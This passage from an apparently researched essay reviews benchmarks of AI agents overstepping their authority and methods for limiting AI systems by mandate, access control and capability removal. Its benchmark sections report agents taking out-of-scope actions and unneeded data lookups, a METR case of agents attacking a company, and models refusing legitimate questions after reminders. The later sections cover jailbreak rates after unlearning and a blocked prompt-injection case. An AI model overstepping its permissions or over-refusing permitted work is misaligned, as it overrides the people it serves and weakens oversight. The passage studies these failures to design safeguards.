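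| Information the agent could look up | Chance that the precise request requires it | Chance that the vague request requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Current account balance | 99% | 95% |
| Savings balance | 4% | 60% |
| Recent purchases | 5% | 40% |
| Bank cards | 0.5% | 15% |
| Address and phone number | 0.5% | 8% |
| People she has paid before | 0.5% | 4% |

With a threshold of 50%, the agent looks up one item for the precise request and two for the vague one. At 10%, it still looks up one for the precise request but four for the vague one. At 1%, it looks up three for the precise request and all six for the vague one.

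The OverAct experiments found a similar pattern. Seven models answered 720 requests in eight fields, including banking, healthcare and travel, with six tools available in each. Every model used more tools than necessary on average, from 1.18 to 2.39 times as many. The models kept almost exactly to the necessary tools when the request was precise, but used about 2.7 times as many when it was vague. Making their output more or less random had no detectable effect, so the extra tool use was not just due to chance.

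These results fit the explanation but don't establish that the models weigh downsides this way. A model that learned from many examples of thorough assistants might behave the same way without estimating any probabilities. Zhang and colleagues present their explanation as an interpretation of the OverAct results.

OverAct also defines necessity strictly, by the literal words of the request, so it counts some welcome lookups as overreach. People who judged 340 of the additional lookups considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% welcome. For vague requests, the welcome share was 15.6%.

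### Exact lists, reasons and asking first

If vague wording encourages overreach, better wording might prevent it. OverAct added five different instructions to the system prompt. Without any of them, the models used an average of 1.72 times as many tools as necessary.

| Additional instruction | Tools used for each necessary tool | Share of necessary tools used |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
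| Ask a question if the request is unclear | 1.09 | 74% |
| Access as little data as possible | 1.18 | 86% |
| Do only what the user explicitly asks | 1.42 | 89% |
| State what the user wants before acting | 1.74 | 96% |

The exact list worked very well, even though only the instruction stopped the models from using other tools. This is the best evidence here that written limits can work. However, writing such a list requires knowing in advance exactly which tools a request will need. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many were allowed. A list broad enough to cover unexpected needs would therefore also permit a good deal of overreach.

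Reminders have had mixed results. After each user's question, Lei and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder to focus on the system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 53.9 to 95.0. But it lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small closed model, from 79.9 to 71.4, because it then refused over 40% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

Caputo proposes requiring AI systems to give reasons for their decisions. The OverAct team tested a small version of this on moderately specific and vague requests. When models had to justify each tool before using it, the number of tools they used for each necessary one rose from 2.28 to 2.42. The researchers suggest that the models treated having a reason as permission. Telling models instead to remove any tool that the request did not justify lowered the figure to 1.74, and combining the two instructions lowered it to 1.68. Giving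 reasons reduced overreach only when the model also had to drop actions with inadequate reasons. The model judged its own reasons in this test, whereas in administrative law a court reviews them.

Longer reasoning does not reliably keep models within their remit. A model can use it to notice a limit or to find an argument for crossing it. On AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. More effort lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 17.0% to 13.9% but raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.2% to 19.6%. On OffTopicEval, turning on reasoning cut Qwen-3 32B's score from 71.6 to 34.2 but raised that of the similar-sized Qwen-3 30B from 65.1 to 88.6.

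Asking the user looks more promising. On AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The association remained after the researchers controlled for model, framework, level of effort and field. But it may not mean that asking prevents overreach, since agents may ask more often on tasks where they are less likely to overstep anyway.

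Another reason for caution is that in 214 of the 313 runs in which agents overstepped and contacted the user, they did so only after their first out-of-scope action. The simulated user also answered every question and consistently refused out-of-scope proposals. Real people get tired of approving things, and the students who wanted to see an email before OpenClaw sent it might have felt differently after many such requests.

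### Do more capable models overstep more?

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* that overreach increased as models improved, which suggests that developers can't rely on better models alone to solve the problem. They designed 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its authority, but each also offered a tempting shortcut outside it. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might have all the information it needed but could also search a manager's mailbox for more.

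Across 13 models, those that completed more tasks also tended to take out-of-scope actions in a larger share of runs (correlation 0.858). Llama-4 Maverick completed 27% of tasks and overstepped in 3% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% and overstepped in 57%. The six models that completed more than 90% of tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs.

At least one run succeeded without any out-of-scope action on 86.18% of the tasks, so success did not usually require overstepping. The other 89 tasks include 54 that no model completed and 35 that models completed only by overstepping.

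The rates are still a poor guide to everyday behaviour. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and their selection process favoured tasks on which agents overstepped. A task passed the automatic check only if this happened in at least two of eight trial runs, and tasks that kept failing the check went to human reviewers. A person who later audited 20 of the final tasks found that only 12 passed every check and that six had no fully satisfactory solution within the agent's authority. Most of the limits were unwritten professional norms, so the benchmark mainly tests whether agents infer unstated limits.

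The AuthorizationBench results, however, suggest that overreach does not simply rise with ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, probably the most capable of the four models tested, had the lowest rate, 10.5%.

The two results can be reconciled, because an agent must be able to search a mailbox before it can search the wrong one, and some of the weaker models in the drift benchmark hardly got started. This alone would make overreach rise with ability. A similar effect appeared when the researchers used software that made the agent plan all its steps first. Qwen3.6-35B then overstepped in 8% of runs instead of 61%, probably in part because it got less done. Its success rate in the runs without overstepping fell from 94% to 23%.

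All four models on AuthorizationBench completed at least 83% of their tasks, so incompetence did much less to limit their rates of overreach. Among models that can do the work, overreach seems to depend heavily on other factors, such as how developers trained them. Even in the drift benchmark, two Qwen models that each completed about 92% of tasks overstepped at rates of 43% and 61%. The surrounding software matters too, since GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 14% in two of the AuthorizationBench frameworks and 19% in the third.

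This explanation is tentative because the two benchmarks have no models in common and use different kinds of tasks. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on security tasks that they could finish only by breaking the stated scope. The models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, with no consistent relation to ability. Developers therefore have to test whether a more capable successor follows its instructions better or worse.

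### From small oversteps to a public mandate

Overreach also happens outside these benchmarks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such reports cannot show how common overreach is, because serious incidents attract more attention than uneventful work. But they are evidence that overreach can be serious and that it persists in some of the newest systems.

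Most of the oversteps in the benchmarks were small. An agent that looks up a customer's savings without being asked has not shown that it would take over tax policy if it could. The benchmarks give agents no chance to do anything like that, and officials would more easily notice and oppose a large step such as a new levy. The studies also don't compare the agents with human assistants, who sometimes read files they don't need too.

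The small oversteps show that an AI system can act on a broader reading of its instructions than the person who wrote them intended, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. This matters for public mandates because legislators often write them in broad terms. A mandate to "protect the health of the nation", like the question "How are my finances?", leaves more room for interpretation than a request for one account balance.

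The cost model suggests that a mandate about safety would make the problem worse. If missing a poisoned well is 99 times as bad as reading an unnecessary record, an AI water system that followed the cost model would consult any record with more than a 1% chance of being relevant. That could include farm accounts, building plans and tax returns. A chief engineer who had the same mandate and weighed the two errors the same way would consult fewer records, partly because she wouldn't know how a tax return could help her find polluted water. Her narrow competence limits which records seem relevant to her, as well as what she could do with them. A general-purpose delegate can see many more connections, many of them real.

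Small oversteps also add up. If the water system makes 10,000 decisions a day and oversteps in one of every 1,000, about a hundredth of the lowest rate on AuthorizationBench, it will overstep ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If reviewers catch 80% of these, they will miss 730 a year, most of them probably too minor for a court to block. The system may also be less likely to stop after the first lapse, as Llama-3.3 70B was.

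The success of exact lists suggests that the mandate would work better if it listed the powers legislators are willing to hand over, since they can't list everything that might affect drinking water. A law could ask the system in general terms to keep water safe, but allow it only to read named records, adjust chlorine doses and send recommendations to ministers. Central banks similarly have broad goals but limited tools.

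The list would have to be short, since models tend to use whatever spare permissions they have. It would need regular revision, and each revision would be a chance to add powers. Engineers could also enforce such a list from outside the system.

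## Tests of removing an AI system's skills or access

Models given an exact list of permitted tools stayed close to their task, but only because they followed the list. A government that doesn't want to rely on the system following instructions can instead remove the system's skills outside its assigned work, or block the data and tools it would need for anything else.

### Drexler's services

The American engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known proposal for keeping AI narrow in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected advanced AI to be a large collection of services rather than the single agent with its own goals that many writers had imagined. Each service would do one kind of task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited resources and time. Together the services could do whatever a general agent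 could, including developing new services, but no single system would have to run everything.

These services had narrow tasks, but their knowledge was sometimes broad. Drexler pointed out that a good translation system needs extensive knowledge of the world, and he thought it could have that knowledge without gaining any aim beyond translating. His model therefore relies on limiting the services' tasks and resources at least as much as on limiting their knowledge.

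The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that can act on their own would be more useful than passive tools, so competition would push developers to build them. Companies now sell general models and give them narrow jobs. Michaud and colleagues cite Drexler in suggesting that a collection of narrow tools might be easier to control, since operating independently in the world takes a wide range of skills.

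### Why narrow skills are hard to separate

A developer can try to build a narrow system by training a small network only on the relevant material. Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task that shows why this can fail. In the hard problem, the network had to determine whether a set of 16 digits, each 0 or 1, contained an odd number of ones. In each of four easier problems, it had to do the same for a different group of four of those digits.

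A network that has learned the easier problems only has to combine their answers, because the total is odd whenever an odd number of the groups are odd. A network trained only on the hard problem gets no reward for partial progress, since knowing 15 of the digits doesn't help it predict the answer. None of the networks trained this way had solved the problem after two billion examples, while those that succeeded with the help of easier problems typically needed fewer than 200 million. If skills in water management build on one another like this, a developer might have to teach a system a lot of general science before it could learn to predict nitrate levels.

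The alternative is to start with a general network and make it narrower. Pruning deletes parts of the network, usually followed by more training to repair the damage. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's answers. The researchers compared both methods with training from scratch on two narrow tasks, recognising handwritten even digits and predicting Python code. Pruning did best on both. For code, it reached a given level of performance with much less training data than the other methods.

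This success doesn't show that engineers can find the part of a network that holds a skill, because after some further training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. The researchers didn't test what else the pruned Python model could do, so it may have kept plenty of unrelated knowledge.

After researchers pruned some artificial networks to keep one skill, a little more training on an unwanted skill often brought part of that skill back. A training penalty that pushed the network to use fewer of its parts solved this problem in their main example.

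Whether narrow systems can match general ones may depend on how general models work. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if a model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to transfer only the ones they want. If it relies on a single general method of reasoning, a narrow system of the same strength may be much harder to build. The single factor behind AI test scores doesn't show which is true, because it may only reflect model size.

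### Leaving medicine out of the training text

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning a field. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models ignorant of medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, because their models were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring. The largest had 1.8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

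A separate classifier marked the medical tokens (words or parts of words) in a large collection of educational web pages. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In another, called token removal, a placeholder replaced them. The researchers compared both with dropping every page that looked medical. For the same loss of skill in medicine, the model lost less skill in biology when tokens were filtered instead of whole pages, because a page about growing vegetables may contain just one sentence about food poisoning.

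The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole pages were dropped instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30.

Prediction improves slowly as computing power grows, so a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean that the model knew 7,000 times less medicine. If prediction error fell by 3.4% with every doubling of computing power, a 7,000-fold difference, or nearly 13 doublings, would make the filtered model's error roughly 55% higher. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to rely on extending the trend below the smallest model in the study, because the models spanned a much smaller range of computing power.

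Filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but had no noticeable effect on their scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science. Another AI model judged their answers to common health questions to be at least ten times less correct after token filtering.

The filtered models still tried to answer, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A system that lacks a skill can therefore behave like one of Ballantyne's trespassers. Training the models to refuse health questions reduced this problem. Those trained with token removal then refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions, so removing knowledge of a field doesn't have to stop a system from recognising it. The model trained without medical pages did worse, refusing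 ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

A model trained on filtered data might still gain the missing knowledge later. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models could learn from the few passages that slip past a filter, or from examples that a search tool finds. They also cite an earlier study in which filtering failed when the missing information was supplied in the conversation. This makes ignorance a weaker limit on AI than on people. A chief engineer given a shelf of books on taxation would need months or years to learn from them, but a capable AI system might be able to use them immediately.

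### Storing knowledge where engineers can delete it

Data filtering works less well when the classifier makes mistakes, and checking billions of words by hand is impractical. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a method that tolerates some mistakes by collecting a subject's knowledge in one part of the network. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology.

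1. They reserved a small share of the components in each layer of the network for biology.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, training changed only the reserved components.
3. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved components off, so the model learned to manage without them.
4. After training, they set the reserved components to zero.

The method still works when some text is unlabelled because, once the reserved components begin to specialise, similar text mostly changes those components even without labels. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from about one million.

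The researchers then tested how easily someone could teach the Wikipedia model biology again. The model needed 350 training steps to reach an ordinary model's level, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU, a standard method for removing knowledge after training. The 350 steps included 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the amount in the original training text. This suggests that the method used on the Wikipedia model had removed most of the knowledge and not just hidden it.

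The main drawback was that training took about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. A model trained without biology articles was also slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Dropping the articles on those subjects as well removed more of its biology knowledge but made it even worse at them.

Shilov and colleagues relied on how well their models predicted text, and the models were too small to test for dangerous skills. But the method has a practical advantage, because a developer can save the full model before deleting anything. A government could use the reduced version every day and keep the full one for emergencies. Rost expects crises to extend a system's powers, and in those same crises the government could then restore the system's skills too.

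### Keeping one field and forgetting the rest

Filtering and localisation remove one subject and leave all the others, but a government that wanted a system only for water would need to remove everything else. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes a model forget as much as possible outside one chosen field, so nobody has to list everything it should forget.

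They started with a general model and had it generate varied text, which served as a sample of what it knew. They then trained it to treat every possible next token in such text as equally likely, which destroys its ability to predict. At the same time, they trained it normally on medical questions and answers. The training minimised

*λF* + (1 − *λ*)*R*

where *F* measures how confidently the model still predicts its own text, *R* measures its errors on the medical material, and *λ* sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. The table shows the results for the largest model tested, which had about seven billion parameters, with *λ* at 0.6.

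| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 50.6% | 47.5% |
| Easier school science questions | 76.3% | 47.9% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 77.3% | 64.2% |
| General knowledge | 44.2% | 23.1% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 71.3% | 0.4% |

The model scored nearly as well on medicine as before. Its general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing among four options, though it kept some science knowledge, probably because that knowledge resembled medicine. The model also almost entirely stopped answering harmful requests. Requests disguised to get past its safety training succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from more than 26%.

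Losing the ability to do arithmetic would be serious for a medical system, because many doses depend on a patient's weight. Yet the medical tests barely detected this loss. A developer who tested a narrow system only on questions from its own field could therefore miss that it had lost a general skill the work requires.

The forgetting was also easy to undo. After the researchers trained a model on 400 ordinary instructions, harmful requests succeeded about 40% of the time. They concluded that the method suppresses harmful skills without fully erasing them, and they recommended it only where nobody will train the model further. They didn't test whether arithmetic came back as easily.

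Sasaki and colleagues also trained a new network on only the 52,000 medical examples. It scored almost zero because it never learned to produce language. This fits Michaud and colleagues' finding that a narrow skill can require broad training, although 52,000 examples are also far too few to teach a network a language.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Access restriction limits what an AI system can do with its skills without removing them. It usually follows the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires.

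AI agents make access harder to restrict because they hand parts of a job to other agents. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) designed a permission system for these handoffs. An agent can open a file only if an unbroken chain of delegations links it to a person who may open the file, and only if it is working within a project that covers the file.

In one example, Alice may read a project's documents and change its code. She delegates to a planning agent, which lets another agent read the documents but gives it no access to the code. If a document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code, the reading agent might be fooled into trying, but the software will block the attempt. When Alice's delegation expires, every agent that depends on it loses access.

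Ibrahim and Li prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent can never gain access unless the chain starts with a person who has it. In simulations with up to 1,000 users, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, although a few were much slower. The proof covers the rules, but the protection works only if every request passes through the checking software.

The protection also depends on how much access the person at the start of the chain has. Ibrahim and Li recommend reusing people's existing permissions, so that an employee's AI assistant could inherit her access to documents. But many people have more access than they need, which is tolerable partly because they lack the time and skill to exploit it. A tax official with permission to open a million returns will never read them all, but an AI system with the same permission might. Reusing human permissions for AI could therefore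 carry over, unnoticed, rules that relied on people's narrow competence.

Each delegation in a chain is supposed to pass on less authority than the one before, but that requires knowing which of two permissions is narrower. Access to one folder is clearly narrower than access to the whole drive. It is less clear whether permission to advise every farm is narrower than permission to give orders to one. The researchers leave such rankings to people in each field, and note that limiting access to data is easier than limiting actions.

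*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a more detailed set of limits, called a delegation envelope. An action falls inside the envelope if it fits the request, relies on acceptable evidence, follows an approved method and is properly authorized. If these conditions stay the same or become stricter, the set of permitted actions cannot grow, because any action that passes the new conditions would also have passed the old ones. This guarantee no longer holds once someone adds a new tool or role.

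Permitted steps can also add up to something nobody meant to allow. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a person who may draft and approve payments, but must not do both for the same payment. Similarly, a water system might be allowed to close any single well for repairs. Closing every well in a farming district would in effect set farm policy, so the rules would also have to cover combinations of actions.

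Some conditions require judgement, such as whether the evidence is good enough. Armesto and Kolb would let an agent act when the probability that it meets all four conditions is high enough, with a higher threshold for more serious actions. If each condition had an independent 98% chance of being met, all four would be met about 92% of the time. That might be enough for ordering a water test but not for closing a reservoir. But if the agent estimates these probabilities itself, the limit again depends partly on the agent.

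Approval rules could reserve the more serious actions for people. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) divides an agent's possible actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose and those it must never take. In the paper's example, an agent that prepares patients to leave hospital can read medical charts on its own and draft instructions for a doctor to approve, but can never sign the discharge order. The creators of this proposal and the delegation envelope have not yet tested their designs in real workplaces.

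### What permissions cannot express

Arora and colleagues note that existing software can enforce lists of permitted tools and required approvals, but that nobody has yet developed a notation for expressing an agent's purpose. If an AI system is allowed to read farm records to trace nitrate in water, the software that grants access can't detect whether the system is also using them to forecast wheat prices. The government could withhold the records, but then the system couldn't trace the nitrate.

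Permissions also give little guidance on how best to use a power. Permission to close wells doesn't determine how many safe wells a system should close to catch one more unsafe one. Armesto and Kolb accept a related limit, stressing that an action can be authorised under an unwise or unjust policy.

Advice is the hardest form of influence to restrict because giving it is the system's purpose. If an AI water system's recommendations usually turned out well, ministers might begin to approve them without much thought. Its influence would then extend to everything the ministers had authority to decide, even though software controls had always kept it within its permissions.

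Removing the system's knowledge of taxation would limit its influence more directly, because ministers would have little reason to take its advice on a fertiliser levy.

### What a water regulator has to know

Removing that knowledge could also make the system worse at managing water. A good regulator uses chemistry to judge what is in the water, law to know what it can require of polluters, and economics to estimate what its decisions will cost. The invented figures below show how quickly this loss can outweigh the benefit of using AI.

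Suppose 40 of every 100 decisions require only chemistry, 25 require chemistry and law, 20 require chemistry and economics, and 15 require all three. A system gets 95% of decisions right when it has all the skills they require and 60% when it lacks any of them. The human staff get 80% right overall.

| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| System with all three skills | 95 |
| System without economics | 83 |
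| System without law | 81 |
| Human staff | 80 |
| System without law or economics | 74 |

A system without either law or economics would do worse than the staff it replaced, so there would be no reason to appoint it. It could still be useful if it handled only the chemistry decisions and left the other 60 to people. If people got 80% of those right, the total would be 86 correct decisions out of 100, nine fewer than with the fully skilled system. This arrangement would restore much of the old dependence between experts, and it is close to Drexler's idea of separate services.

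An ignorant system might also intrude on other people's work without realising it. A regulator that knew no economics might close the wells that a farming town depends on without considering the farms. To stay out of farm policy, it would have to recognise when a decision would affect farming. The models that learned to refuse health questions suggest a system can recognise a field without being competent in it, but identifying a medical question is much easier than foreseeing the economic effects of closing a well.

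### Comparing the three limits

| Limit | What it depends on | How it fails | Whether people can reverse it | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | The system follows the text, or someone can make it comply | The system interprets vague wording broadly or ignores the text | Easily, by rewriting it | Usually small, but strict wording can make the system refuse proper requests |
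| Access restriction | Software checks every request, and people grant only narrow permissions | Permitted steps combine in harmful ways, the system breaks through the controls, or people act on its advice | Easily, by granting more access | Very little delay, but the system may lack data or powers it could use well |
| Capability restriction | The unwanted skill is really absent, and the job doesn't require it | Knowledge slips into training, returns with further training or arrives in a document | Depends on the method: quickly after unlearning, with substantial retraining after filtering, or by switching to a saved full model after localisation | Small for distant subjects, larger for neighbouring ones, and sometimes severe for general skills |

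An easily reversed limit is useful if the limit turns out to be a mistake, but it also makes it easier to expand an AI system's role gradually. A parliament can give an AI water-management system access to tax records in an afternoon. Teaching the system about taxation would take longer if the developer had filtered the subject out of its training data, which would give people more time to object. But if the developer had used unlearning to remove the skill, a contractor's routine training might restore it by accident.

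Access and capability restrictions can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A system with no knowledge of taxation will stay that way for longer if it can't search the internet for tax manuals. A system that isn't skilled at breaking into computers will have more trouble getting around the software that limits its access. An AI water regulator hardly needs that skill, so removing it should do little harm, although developers would have to check that the system could still write ordinary code as well as before.

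The experiments suggest that removing a subject from an AI system harms its skills in neighbouring subjects more than in distant ones. Removing skills should therefore do the least harm to the system's other work when the aim is to prevent a sudden leap, such as an AI system that manages water taking up military planning. But the World Bank and the IMF mostly expanded into areas connected to their existing work, and a water system would probably do the same, moving from nitrate to drainage and then to farm prices. It has the most reason to understand those subjects, so a government would probably have to let it keep those skills and restrict its access instead.
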